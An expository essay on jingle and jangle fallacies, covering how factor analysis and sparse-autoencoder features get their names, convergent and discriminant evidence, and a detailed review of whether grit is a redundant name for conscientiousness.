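# Jingle and jangle fallacies: when names mislead about statistically extracted constructs

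## The two fallacies and how extracted constructs get their names

The jingle fallacy is inferring that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is inferring that two things are different because their names differ. Psychologists have warned against both for about a century, mostly when discussing tests and questionnaires. The warnings now also apply to research on neural networks, where one program extracts thousands of patterns and another names them.

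A British pint is 568 millilitres and an American pint is 473. An American cook who reads "a pint of milk" in a British recipe and pours in an American pint commits a jingle fallacy, and the batter gets a sixth less milk than it should. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same painkiller. A traveller who has taken a full dose of paracetamol and then adds acetaminophen, thinking it is a different drug, commits a jangle fallacy and risks an overdose.

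The cook could have settled the matter with a measuring jug, but psychologists usually have no equivalent tool. They study constructs such as conscientiousness, intelligence and depression, which are attributes that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from measurements. A measure is any procedure that yields a score, such as a questionnaire or a timed task, and a label is the name someone gives a construct or a measure. Two psychologists who want to know whether their questionnaires capture the same construct can compare the questions, the scores and the labels, and the labels are by far the quickest to read.

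Britain and America use "pint" for different volumes, but an error arises only when someone reasons as if the volumes were equal. The literature does not consistently separate the naming from the faulty reasoning. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, describe both fallacies as mistaken labelling that leads researchers to a false assumption. Their example of a jingle is the label "orderliness" on two questionnaire statements, "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", which look more like spontaneity and untidiness. Their example of a jangle is "I finish whatever I begin", which can serve as a statement about grit or about conscientiousness. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, applies the terms to the naming itself, so a jingle fallacy exists as soon as two measures of different constructs have the same name. If the fallacy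 is instead the faulty reasoning, a researcher who finds two such measures must still show that someone assumed they measure the same construct.

For example, the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and the Nelson Denny Reading Test both contain a part called "reading comprehension". *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports that scores on these two parts correlated only .21 in one earlier study and .15 in another. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one rises exactly as the other falls.) The readers in both studies ranged from average to very skilled, and leaving out weak readers tends to shrink correlations, so the tests might agree better in a group that included them. Still, the shared name is a weak reason to compare a finding from one test with a finding from the other.

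In 1995, the personality psychologist Jack Block wrote that the jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist" and that the jangle fallacy produces "useless redundancies" (quoted in Gardiner, *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*). Researchers have put more work into the redundancies. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, attributes this to the available tools, since a high correlation between two differently named questionnaires is easy to spot. Redundancies are common in research on work attitudes. For example, one scale for "work passion" includes the statement "My work is a passion for me", and a scale for "love of the job" includes a statement that work is more than a job, "it is a passion". Hartman worries that a field looking for redundancy will merge constructs it should keep separate, such as the fairness of outcomes and the fairness of the procedures that lead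 to them, which are both called "organizational justice".

Hartman also lists jingles as difficult to detect with the usual statistics. The reading tests suggest a simpler explanation for their neglect. Giving both tests to the same people would reveal the mismatch, but researchers see no reason to do so when the tests share a name.

### Who coined the terms

The idea is older than either term. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth were studying whether practice at one mental task helps with others. They concluded that improving one mental function need not improve functions "commonly called by the same name", and might even harm them. They saw "attention" as shorthand for many separate tendencies to attend to particular kinds of material, and thought that someone who is good at one of these may be poor at another.

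Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies*, trace the jingle fallacy to Thorndike's 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement, and the jangle fallacy to Truman Kelley's 1927 *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*. Hartman does the same. Some other accounts credit Kelley with both terms, and others say Thorndike borrowed "jingle" from a logician named Aikins, whom neither Hanfstingl and colleagues nor Hartman mention.

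Kelley's example of a jangle was the pair "intelligence" and "achievement". Suppose a school gives its pupils an intelligence test and an achievement test, and treats a gap between the two scores as a sign that a child is not working hard enough. That interpretation makes sense only if the tests measure different things. If they measure nearly the same thing, the gap is mostly random error, and the school is wrong to blame the child for it.

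The fallacies have since picked up extra names of their own. Hanfstingl and colleagues note that some psychologists discuss them as the "déjà-variable" phenomenon.

### How factor analysis yields factors without names

Many constructs in psychology are accepted because of factor analysis, a family of methods that accounts for the correlations among a set of measures by computing a smaller number of variables, called factors. The reasoning is that measures correlate because they have a common source. A loading expresses how strongly a measure depends on a factor.

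With a single factor, the correlation between two measures should equal the product of their loadings. For example, three invented tests might have loadings of .8 for vocabulary, .7 for reading and .6 for analogies. Vocabulary and reading should then correlate .56, vocabulary and analogies .48, and reading and analogies .42. In practice the analyst has the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. For vocabulary, .56 times .48, divided by .42, is .64, and the square root of .64 is the loading of .8. This calculation produces only the loadings. A person chooses the name "verbal ability" by looking at the tests with the highest loadings and thinking of something that covers them all.

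With two or more factors the naming gets harder, because the loadings are no longer unique. As Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, explain, infinitely many tables of loadings account for the same correlations equally well. Here are two of them for four invented tests:

| Test | Solution A, factor 1 | Solution A, factor 2 | Solution B, factor 1 | Solution B, factor 2 |
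|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Reading | .70 | .30 | .71 | .28 |
| Arithmetic | .30 | .70 | .71 | −.28 |
| Algebra | .30 | .70 | .71 | −.28 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives the correlation that a solution implies between them. Apart from rounding, both solutions give .58 for vocabulary with reading and .42 for vocabulary with arithmetic. An analyst with solution A would probably write about verbal ability and mathematical ability, while one with solution B would write about general ability and a leaning towards words over numbers. These are different theories of the mind, but they fit the data equally well.

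Analysts choose among the solutions by "rotating" the factors, which means turning the axes until the loadings are easy to interpret. They usually aim for what the psychologist Louis Thurstone called simple structure, in which each factor has high loadings for its own set of measures and low loadings for the rest. This convention is sensible, but it tends to produce factors that are easy to interpret, so an analyst's ability to name a factor easily is weak evidence that the name is right.

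Questionnaires add another complication because their measures are sentences. *What are we really measuring?* argues that questionnaire factors reflect patterns of wording as much as patterns in psychology. Two groups of questions may load on separate factors because they use different vocabulary, and questions may load on the same factor because they are phrased similarly. If this is right, an analyst who names a factor after the words its questions share may be describing their wording rather than a psychological construct.

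### Tom Swift and the metal boxes

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, tested the naming step on objects whose real dimensions were known. Tom Swift, a fictional researcher at a metals company, knows some factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. He has to find a short scheme for classifying 63 unfamiliar objects in the company's basement. The objects are solid rectangular boxes, seven each of nine metals from aluminium to gold.

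Swift's staff take 11 measurements of every box. Five of them contain all the information: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six, such as volume, weight and surface area, can be calculated from these by addition and multiplication. A perfect scheme with five dimensions therefore exists.

Swift's analysis returned three factors, which together accounted for 90.7 percent of the variance in the measurements. Swift went by the measures with loadings of about .70 or more in size, and named the factors accordingly:

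| Measures and their loadings | Swift's name for the factor |
|---|---|
| Thickness −.94, volume −.93, surface area −.86, width −.74, weight −.72, total edge length −.70 | Compactness |
| Density .96, cost per pound .92 | Intensity |
| Length −.95, internal diagonal −.88, cross-sectional area −.74 | Shortness |

The names are plausible but useless to anyone who wants to understand boxes. A box that is thin, narrow and light is compact, in a way, and "intensity" sounds scientific. But "compactness" combines thickness with width, and "intensity" covers two properties that are unrelated in principle. "Shortness" got its name from a minus sign, which is arbitrary because a factor accounts for the correlations just as well if the signs of all its loadings are reversed. Preacher and MacCallum reprint Armstrong's loadings without the minus signs but keep the names, so the longest boxes in their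 table score highest on "shortness".

Swift's three factors summarised 90.7 percent of the variance, but that figure would have been the same whatever Swift had called them, so it was not evidence that the names were right.

Surface area and volume correlated .969 across the paper's 63 boxes, a detail that bears on every later argument about jangles. A researcher who found such a correlation between two questionnaires would conclude that they measure one thing under two names. For these boxes that conclusion does little harm, since either number predicts the other. But the correlation depended on which boxes happened to be in the basement, and the conclusion fails for boxes of other shapes. A cube two feet on a side and a slab three feet by three feet by six inches both have a surface area of 24 square feet, but the cube's volume is 8 cubic feet and the slab's is 4.5. Armstrong makes the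 same point with a very thin box.

When Swift kept four factors instead of three, the result improved. Thickness, length and width each got a factor, while density and cost per pound still shared one. Swift then added nine more properties of the metals, including hardness, melting point and reflectivity, and obtained five factors, named impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong's satire had a real target. In 1949 the psychologist Raymond Cattell had extracted 12 factors from 72 variables on 69 national cultures, with names that included "enlightened affluence" and "bourgeois philistinism".

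Preacher and MacCallum reply that Armstrong blamed factor analysis for Swift's mistakes in using it. Swift had used principal components analysis, which summarises all the variance in the measures, including random error, whereas factor analysis models only the variance that measures share. Researchers often call both methods "factor analysis", which is itself something of a jingle. Swift had also chosen the number of factors by a poor rule of thumb and forced the factors to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong's procedure made each box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. Preacher and MacCallum generated 10,000 sets of dimensions by that procedure and found that thickness and width correlated .60.

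They then repeated the analysis with better methods on a reconstruction of the data, and extracted four factors that were allowed to correlate, which means loadings can exceed 1. Thickness loaded 1.06 on one factor, width 1.02 on another and length 1.06 on a third, so anyone would name these three factors correctly.

The repair works, which shows that factor analysis does not inherently produce nonsense. It reduces the naming problem in Armstrong's analysis but does not solve it. Density and cost per pound still shared the fourth factor, with loadings of 1.00 and .75, and keeping a fifth factor did not separate them but only added a weak factor that was hard to interpret. Preacher and MacCallum point out that each property had too few measures to support its own factor, and they would accept a combined density and cost factor. That factor is a fair summary of these boxes, but it does not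 hold for metals in general, since lead is dense and cheap. A label that fitted the combined factor would invite people to treat density and price as one property.

The correct names were also easier to find because the data included direct measurements. "Thickness" is the obvious label for a factor when one of the measures is thickness itself, but conscientiousness cannot be measured directly. As a partial substitute, Armstrong recommends that researchers write down before the analysis how many factors they expect, what they are and how they should relate. If the results agree with the prediction, that is evidence for the theory. A name chosen after the analysis provides no such test, because the results could not have contradicted it.

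### Checking a label against other measures

Researchers can test a labeled measure with two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence shows that measures said to capture the same construct agree, and discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not respond to constructs it is not meant to capture. A new shyness questionnaire should agree with an existing one and with friends' ratings of shyness. It should not rank people by vocabulary or by how sad they felt that morning. A questionnaire that passes only the convergent test might be measuring general unhappiness, which also makes people avoid parties.

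Researchers supply discriminant evidence less often than convergent evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examines 17 papers that score texts for social attributes such as "bias" or "ideology" using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Ten of the papers defined their construct fully. One gave full convergent evidence, 12 gave some and four gave none. No paper gave full discriminant evidence, though 11 gave some and six gave none. Two papers can therefore both report a score for "bias" while measuring different mixtures of things. *The Proxy Presumption* calls this a textbook setting for the jangle fallacy, but it is a jingle, because the papers use one name for several things.

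Any judgement about agreement has to allow for measurement error. Think of each observed score as a true score plus random error. The error in one questionnaire has no connection with the error in another, so it spreads the scores out without adding to what they share, and the observed correlation comes out too low. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. With the reliabilities of both measures in hand, one can estimate the correlation they would have without any error:

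$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

Suppose that a questionnaire on "shyness" and a questionnaire on "social reticence" correlate .68, with reliabilities of .82 and .80. The product of the reliabilities is .656 and its square root is .81. Dividing .68 by .81 gives a corrected correlation of .84.

Correcting for random error raises the proportion of variance that the two measures share, which is the square of their correlation, from 46 percent to about 70 percent. Someone who suspects a jangle will stress this overlap, while someone who wants to keep both names will stress the remaining 30 percent or so, which random error can no longer explain. The formula does not determine how much unshared variance justifies a second name.

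The correction also depends on good estimates of reliability. With reliabilities of .60 and .65, the same .68 would be corrected to 1.09, which is impossible for a correlation and means that some assumption has failed. If the errors are not independent, perhaps because people filled in both questionnaires in the same bad mood, the observed correlation is already too high and the correction raises it further. Unreliability is a poor explanation for the low correlation between the two reading comprehension tests. Even if each had a reliability of only .70, the correction would raise their correlation from .21 to .30.

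Two measures can both correlate with an accepted standard without correlating with each other. Researchers often cite agreement with a standard to defend a shared label, but it is weaker support than it seems. For example, suppose a coach rates athletes on "fitness" by adding up strength and stamina in equal parts, in a group where the two are unrelated. If one fitness test measures only strength and another only stamina, the tests have zero correlation with each other, yet each correlates .71 with the coach's ratings, which would pass as decent convergent evidence in most journals.

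The general rule is that if measures A and B correlate $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ with a standard C, then the correlation between A and B must lie within these limits:

$$r_{AC}\,r_{BC} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AC}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If two measures each correlate .70 with the standard, their correlation with each other must lie within .49 ± .51, which means anywhere from −.02 (essentially unrelated) to 1.00 (perfectly correlated). To guarantee a correlation of even .50 between them, each would have to correlate about .87 with the standard.

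We can draw each measure as an arrow, so that the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of .70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two arrows that are each at this angle to a third can point in the same direction, or they can be on opposite sides of it, about 91 degrees apart.

The best remedy is to correlate A with B directly, then compare how each correlates with outside criteria such as school marks or income. If two measures capture one construct, these correlations should be similar. Blötner recommends predicting which criteria the two measures should correlate with equally and which differently, and setting cutoffs for how similar the two overall patterns must be.

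### Directions, probes and features in neural networks

The picture of arrows applies almost unchanged to neural networks. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and computes a new list at each successive layer. These numbers are the network's internal activity. Each list marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space, and a point's position along the line gives its score. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, so, as with the coach and the two fitness tests, two directions can each lie fairly close to a third and still be at right angles to each other.

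A common way to find a direction is to take the average activity on, say, angry texts and subtract the average activity on calm ones. The researcher would naturally label the result "anger", but if the angry texts also contained more swearing and capital letters, the direction will reflect those too.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns from examples to detect a concept in a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers can go further by steering, which means adding or removing activity along a direction while the network runs and watching how the output changes. Psychologists can rarely do anything comparable to a person. But the direction's label is still a matter of interpretation, because output that becomes angrier under steering has probably also become ruder and less formal.

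A finding can be right even when its wording is stronger than such evidence warrants. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which grades interpretability claims by the type of evidence behind them, discusses a paper that wrote of "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm inside a network. It attributes that paper's strong wording to linguistic convention. The paper's methods, which included disabling parts of the network, did not strictly warrant the phrase, but several groups had replicated the findings, and the paper had made specific predictions that could have failed.

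Researchers who use directions and probes start with a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder starts without one, and is the method in this field most similar to factor analysis. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of items and reconstructs the first network's activity as a sum of them. Training rewards both a close match to the original activity and the use of only a few items at a time. Each item, called a feature, has a direction and a strength that varies with the input and is usually zero. Like Swift's factors, features come out of the calculation with numbers but no names.

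A dictionary may hold many thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers use a language model to name them. The model receives passages of text on which a feature was strongly active and writes a short description of what they have in common, called an automated label. Swift named factors in the same way, by reading down a column of high loadings. Researchers typically check an automated label by testing whether another model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

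Naming features from a sparse autoencoder can go wrong in the same way. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with an autoencoder trained on a model's activity on 7,008 stories. Each of the twelve strongest features was named from the stories on which it was most active. The names included "domestic subversion via intimate voice" and "alien-POV human-exceptionalism reveal". A judge then scored every story using each name as a marking criterion, but the scores did not measure the features. The paper concludes that the naming procedure failed, and leaves open whether a better description of the features exists.

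A label can be tested this way because it implies a prediction. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) states that a feature whose label describes content should respond to that content however someone writes it. A feature labeled "grief" should be active on an English sentence about grief and on a Russian paraphrase of it, which changes the language, script and wording. Activity on both sentences would be convergent evidence in the psychologists' sense, and inactivity on sentences about other topics, such as hospitals or rain, would be discriminant evidence.

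The word "feature" is itself prone to the jingle fallacy. *Represented but misread* (2026), which combines the psychology of judgment with interpretability research, includes tables of terms because the two fields sometimes use one word for different ideas. Its entry "feature–label correlation" refers to how well a property of a text, such as its length, goes with the correct answer. The feature here belongs to the text rather than to a network, and "label" does not mean a name. Wulff and Mata use "feature extraction" to mean obtaining embeddings from a language model. In papers on sparse autoencoders, a feature is one item of the learned dictionary, and elsewhere in interpretability research it can be any concept that a network represents, whether or not a dictionary contains an item for it. So "the model has a feature for sentiment" might mean that a dictionary contains such an item, or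 it might be a claim about how the model works, and evidence that the item exists is not yet evidence for that claim.

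## Grit and conscientiousness

A well-known recent dispute over a jangle concerns grit. In 2007 the psychologist Angela Duckworth and three colleagues proposed the trait to help explain why some people achieve more than others who are equally talented. Duckworth later wrote a bestselling book about it, and many teachers took up the idea. Critics say that grit is a new name for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, hard-working and reliable. Conscientiousness is one of the "Big Five", the broad traits that personality psychologists use most often. The other four are openness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

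### The definition and the questions

*Grit* (Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues, 2007) defined grit as "perseverance and passion for long-term goals". It has two facets, or narrower traits within the broad one. Perseverance of effort is the tendency to keep working despite setbacks, and consistency of interest is the tendency to keep the same goals for years. Grit accounted for an average of 4 percent of the variance in success, equivalent to a correlation of .20. The measures of success were the education that adults had completed, the grades of 138 Ivy League students, rank in a national spelling contest, and whether cadets at the West Point military academy stayed on.

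Duckworth and colleagues knew from the start that grit overlapped with conscientiousness. Jesse Singal's *The Weak Case for Grit*, in Nautilus, quotes their explanation that the overlap is with the achievement side of conscientiousness, but that grit emphasises "long-term stamina rather than short-term intensity". On this view, a student who hands in every essay on time but changes subject every year is conscientious but not gritty.

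Psychologists had measured something very similar long before 2007. *True Grit*, an article from Duckworth's laboratory published by the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of the earliest published studies of personality, in which Edward Webb collected teachers' ratings of their students. One rating was for the "tendency not to abandon tasks from mere changeability" and another was for the tendency not to abandon them "in the face of obstacles". These phrases describe consistency and perseverance well. In a later reanalysis of Webb's data, both ratings loaded on conscientiousness.

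The table below lists statements from grit questionnaires next to statements from the Big Five Inventory–2, a personality questionnaire that divides conscientiousness into three facets. Most of these statements appear in Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), *New wine in an old bottle*, or in Lechner, Danner and Rammstedt (2019), *Grit (effortful persistence) can be measured with a short scale*.

| Trait and facet | Sample statements |
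|---|---|
| Grit: perseverance of effort | "I finish whatever I begin"; "I am a hard worker" |
| Grit: consistency of interest (agreeing lowers the score) | "New projects sometimes distract me from previous ones"; "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one" |
| Conscientiousness: productiveness | "persistent, works until the task is finished"; "efficient, gets things done" |
| Conscientiousness: responsibility | "reliable, can always be counted on" |
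| Conscientiousness: organization | "systematic, likes to keep things in order" |

"I finish whatever I begin" and "works until the task is finished" are so similar that either could appear in the other's questionnaire. Neither of the perseverance statements in the table mentions the long time span that is supposed to distinguish grit from conscientiousness. Other grit statements do, such as one about "projects that take more than a few months to complete", which counts towards consistency rather than perseverance.

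### How closely the scores agree

Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) conducted a meta-analysis, *Much ado about grit*, of 584 effect sizes from 88 independent samples totaling 66,807 people. Schmidt and colleagues cite its corrected correlation between grit and conscientiousness as .84. Credé told an interviewer that this made grit "a new label slapped on an existing variable" (Aldeman, *Much Ado About Grit*).

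Credé and colleagues then asked how well grit predicts academic performance among equally conscientious people. Lechner and colleagues report the results as regression weights, which give the expected change in performance, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and conscientiousness stays the same. The weight was −.02 for overall grit and −.05 for consistency, so both added almost nothing. The weight for perseverance was .25, which is large enough to need explaining if grit is merely conscientiousness.

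The meta-analysis also failed to confirm that the two facets form one higher trait, but two facets allow very little testing of that claim. Two loadings on a higher factor have to be estimated from a single correlation, and infinitely many pairs fit it equally well. For example, a correlation of .80 is the product of loadings of .80 and 1.00, but also of about .89 and .90.

The .84 correlation between grit and conscientiousness is less damaging to grit than it looks, because any facet correlates highly with the broad trait that contains it. Grit is redundant if it matches either conscientiousness as a whole or a part of it that already has a name. If it matches a part that no one has named, it is a new facet. Even a very high correlation with conscientiousness as a whole can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers have to look at individual statements or at the existing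 facets.

In *Grit and Conscientiousness*, Ponnock, Muenks and colleagues (2020) gave a diverse sample of adolescents questionnaires on both traits and ran a factor analysis on the answers to individual statements instead of correlating the total scores. If grit were a separate trait, the grit statements should load together and apart from the conscientiousness statements. Instead, the factor structures overlapped strongly, and the researchers concluded that the two "are not unique constructs". They also found that conscientiousness and perseverance predicted students' grades more strongly than consistency did. This difference doesn't fit well with their conclusion, because a facet that merely repeated conscientiousness should have predicted grades about as well as conscientiousness did.

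Schmidt and colleagues compared the facets directly in an online sample of 1,244 German adults (their method section gives 1,224). They measured each facet of grit with three statements and each facet of conscientiousness with four. Their statistical model corrected the correlations for random error and for some people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content.

| | Productiveness | Responsibility | Organization | Consistency |
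|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | .94 | .80 | .52 | .80 |
| Consistency | .73 | .81 | .41 | – |
| Productiveness | – | .91 | .71 | .73 |

Perseverance, one half of grit, shares 88 percent of its variance with productiveness, a facet of conscientiousness. Consistency, the other half, shares at most 66 percent with any facet of conscientiousness. Perseverance also correlates more strongly with productiveness than with consistency, and consistency correlates about as strongly with responsibility, another facet of conscientiousness, as with perseverance. These correlations imply that total scores for grit and conscientiousness would correlate about .80 if neither contained random error, which is near the .84 in the meta-analysis. A single correlation between the totals can therefore hide the difference between perseverance, which almost duplicates a facet of conscientiousness, and consistency,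 which doesn't.

Schmidt and colleagues had set .95 as the correlation at which two facets would count as indistinguishable, and the .94 for perseverance fell just below it. (It reached .95 in a second model, which removed whatever the facets shared with organization.) Productiveness and responsibility correlate .91, and both are established facets of the questionnaire. Anyone who would drop perseverance because of the .94 should at least have some doubts about separating those two.

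The perseverance score was also unreliable, at .57, because it came from only three statements. Productiveness had a reliability of .73, so the correlation before correction would have been roughly .61. If the true reliability of the perseverance score were .65, the corrected correlation would be .88 instead of .94. I would not read much into the second decimal place, but even .88 is very high for two traits with different names.

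The grit facets matched the conscientiousness facets well but imperfectly in their correlations with outside criteria. Perseverance correlated .22 with income, .29 with self-rated health, and .12 with education, while productiveness correlated .17, .21, and −.01 with the same criteria. Consistency differed more, correlating .30 with a test of general knowledge, compared with .19 for responsibility and −.08 for productiveness.

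Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who are genetically less alike, to estimate how far the genetic influences on one trait also affect another. This overlap is called a genetic correlation. In *Genetic and environmental architecture of conscientiousness in adolescence*, Takahashi, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied about 2,000 pairs of Japanese twins and found a genetic correlation of .90 between grit and conscientiousness, while the scores themselves correlated .79. Lechner and colleagues cite a British twin study with a similar genetic correlation, .86, between perseverance and conscientiousness.

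The genetic evidence is less uniform than those two figures suggest. Takahashi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which grit shared only about half of its genetic variance with conscientiousness, which corresponds to a genetic correlation of about .71. In their own data, the environmental influences on grit and on conscientiousness that twins do not share correlated only .60, although measurement error lowers that figure. Facets of one trait would also share many genetic influences, so a high genetic correlation is consistent with grit being either a facet of conscientiousness or redundant with it.

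### The case for keeping the name

Duckworth has conceded much to her critics but still defends the construct. In NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016), she placed grit in "the conscientiousness family" but maintained that it predicts outcomes independently. She agreed that its effects are small to medium in size and that a 2009 paper had described one result badly. The paper stated that cadets with high grit scores were "99% more likely" to complete their summer training, but the correct claim was that their odds of completing it were 99 percent higher. The completion rate was 95 percent for all cadets and 98 percent for the grittiest. Duckworth also said she was thinking about revising the questions on passion.

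If grit is a facet of conscientiousness, much of the evidence against it is weaker. Sprinting speed is part of athletic fitness, but a coach choosing a relay team wants to know how fast people sprint, and a general fitness score is a poor substitute. Similarly, a university might care whether applicants will persist with a long project but not whether they keep a tidy desk.

The correlation of .84 also leaves about 29 percent of the variance unshared, even after correction for random error. Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest that some of this comes from organization, which is part of conscientiousness but hardly covered by grit, and some from consistency, which is part of grit but only partly captured by the conscientiousness questionnaire. The difference in consistency supports treating grit as a separate construct, while the difference in organization shows only that grit is narrower.

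Defenders can also point to evidence on careers. Lechner and colleagues gave a five-item grit scale, mostly about perseverance, to a large sample of German adults, of whom 2,246 had jobs. Grit predicted income, job prestige and job satisfaction even after accounting for cognitive ability and social background. It also predicted career engagement, such as working overtime and taking training courses. When the researchers modelled grit as a facet of conscientiousness, the part of it that general conscientiousness did not cover still predicted career success about as well, but it predicted engagement only in some respects.

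The other career studies that Lechner and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, grit predicted which sales representatives would still be in their jobs six months later, even after controlling for the Big Five and sales experience. In a large Japanese sample, grit was associated with engagement at work after controlling for conscientiousness, but it was unrelated to income. In a small Romanian study of several workplace outcomes, grit improved predictions beyond the Big Five for only one, a measure of helpful behaviour towards the organisation.

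Critics often cite a 2020 study by Chen Zisman and Yoav Ganzach, described by Singal, which examined a representative sample of Americans. Intelligence contributed at least 48 times as much as grit to educational success and 13 times as much to success in the job market, which is evidence against the claim that grit is the secret of achievement. Conscientiousness was also twice as useful as grit, which complicates the view that the two are the same. If the two questionnaires measured the same thing equally well, they should have predicted success equally well. Either they measure somewhat different things or one measures the same thing less well, and these results alone do not settle which.

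### Why added prediction does not prove distinctness

The career studies, like the .25 for perseverance, are evidence of incremental validity, the prediction a measure adds when another is already in use. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows why a measure can add prediction without measuring anything new.

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and drownings. On hot days people buy more ice cream, and more people drown in swimming pools. Controlling for temperature should remove the connection between sales and deaths. But suppose a researcher has only people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of .40. In the simulated data, sales and deaths correlated .49 at first and .33 after controlling for the ratings. Controlling for the actual temperature brought the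 correlation down to −.02. The ratings had removed only part of the effect of heat, so sales and deaths remained correlated. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, this spurious connection appeared 92 percent of the time.

The same thing happens when two questionnaires measure a single trait. Suppose that the trait correlates .30 with some outcome, such as grades, and that each questionnaire has a reliability of .80. Random error lowers the correlation between each questionnaire and the outcome to

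$$.30 \times \sqrt{.80} = .268$$

so one questionnaire on its own explains .268 squared, or .072, of the variance in the outcome. The two questionnaires correlate .80 with each other, since they share the trait and nothing else. For two predictors that correlate equally with the outcome, the variance they explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{2r^2}{1 + r_{12}} = \frac{2 \times .072}{1.80} = .080$$

where $r$ is the correlation of each with the outcome and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. The second questionnaire has raised the explained variance from .072 to .080, although it measures nothing new. It helps because its errors differ from those of the first, so using both amounts to using one longer and more reliable questionnaire. A perfectly reliable measure of the trait would reach .090.

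An increase of .008 is small, but a study with about 900 people has an 80 percent chance of finding it statistically significant. Because the two questionnaires are interchangeable, adding either one to the other improves the prediction of grades. A researcher could therefore report in good faith that "grit" and "conscientiousness" contribute independently to grades, even though both questionnaires measure the same trait.

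Westfall and Yarkoni call this reasoning the "argument for separable constructs" and calculate how often it misleads. If the trait correlates .50 with the outcome and both reliabilities are .80, a study of 300 people will wrongly find two constructs more than 65 percent of the time. Larger samples make this mistake more likely because they improve the chance of detecting any increase in prediction, including one that comes entirely from measurement error. With enough people, the wrong conclusion becomes practically certain.

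Westfall and Yarkoni also found the problem in real data, including data on conscientiousness. In an American community sample, 604 people had filled in two personality questionnaires that each measure conscientiousness, and had reported how often they did things in 60 categories of behaviour. In ordinary regressions, each conscientiousness score appeared to improve on the other's prediction of many of the behaviours. Westfall and Yarkoni then used structural equation models, which estimate the underlying traits from the separate questions and so account for random error. In these models, the two scores almost never made separate contributions. If one of the questionnaires had been labelled a test of "diligence", the ordinary regressions would have seemed to support a new construct.

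Random error probably does not fully explain why perseverance adds prediction. The second questionnaire in the worked example gets a regression weight of about .15, whereas Credé and colleagues found .25 for perseverance. But even without random error, a questionnaire that duplicates only one facet of a trait can add prediction when researchers control for the whole trait.

Schmidt and colleagues reported that productiveness correlated .21 with self-rated health, organization correlated .09, and the two facets correlated .71 with each other. A broad score that averaged the two facets, measured without error, would explain 2.6 percent of the variance in health. Adding an exact copy of productiveness to the regression would raise this to 5.1 percent. The copy contains no new information, but it lets the regression give more weight to the facet that matters for health. Controlling for a broad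 conscientiousness score is therefore a weak test of whether perseverance is new, and researchers would have to control for productiveness itself.

Schmidt and colleagues similarly point out that the earlier research may have overestimated what perseverance contributes, because it did not measure productiveness separately. The same doubt applies to the German career study by Lechner and colleagues. Their models allow for random error, so the ice cream problem is not the main worry. But they compared grit with general conscientiousness, and they themselves describe grit as hardly different from established facets such as industriousness, which is another name for productiveness. Their results may show that productive people do well at work, a useful finding that doesn't require a new construct.

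### Which parts of the charge hold

The case for a jangle fallacy is strongest for the perseverance facet of grit. Questionnaire items for perseverance and productiveness use almost the same words, the two scores nearly match, and perseverance's extra predictive power has an ordinary explanation. Schmidt and colleagues agree that this facet is an example of the fallacy.

This conclusion applies to the existing questions, and the idea behind them may still be sound. Surface area and volume were almost perfectly correlated across Armstrong's boxes, yet they are different properties. Many people may finish every day's work but abandon every project that takes years, and their answers to a statement like "I am a hard worker" would not identify them. Schmidt and colleagues suggest writing questions that are more explicitly about long-term goals. If answers to such questions distinguished these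 people from others, and predicted their careers better than productiveness did, that would provide the support Duckworth's original distinction now lacks.

The jangle charge mostly fails against consistency of interest, because no facet in the conscientiousness questionnaire matches it closely. But researchers disagree about whether consistency predicts anything useful. Datu (2021), in *Beyond Passion and Perseverance*, defends grit as different from conscientiousness, but reports studies in which perseverance was associated with students' engagement and adjustment while consistency was not. Singal describes an international survey of thousands of people in which consistency had weak or even negative correlations with well-being. In Schmidt and colleagues' data, however, consistency predicted a range of outcomes about as well as perseverance did, and predicted general knowledge better than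 any other facet.

Combining the two facets in one score may be a worse mistake than giving grit a new name. A dogged worker who changes goals every few months can get the same score as someone who has loved the violin for twenty years but seldom practises. Treating them as alike because both are "moderately gritty" would be a jingle fallacy.

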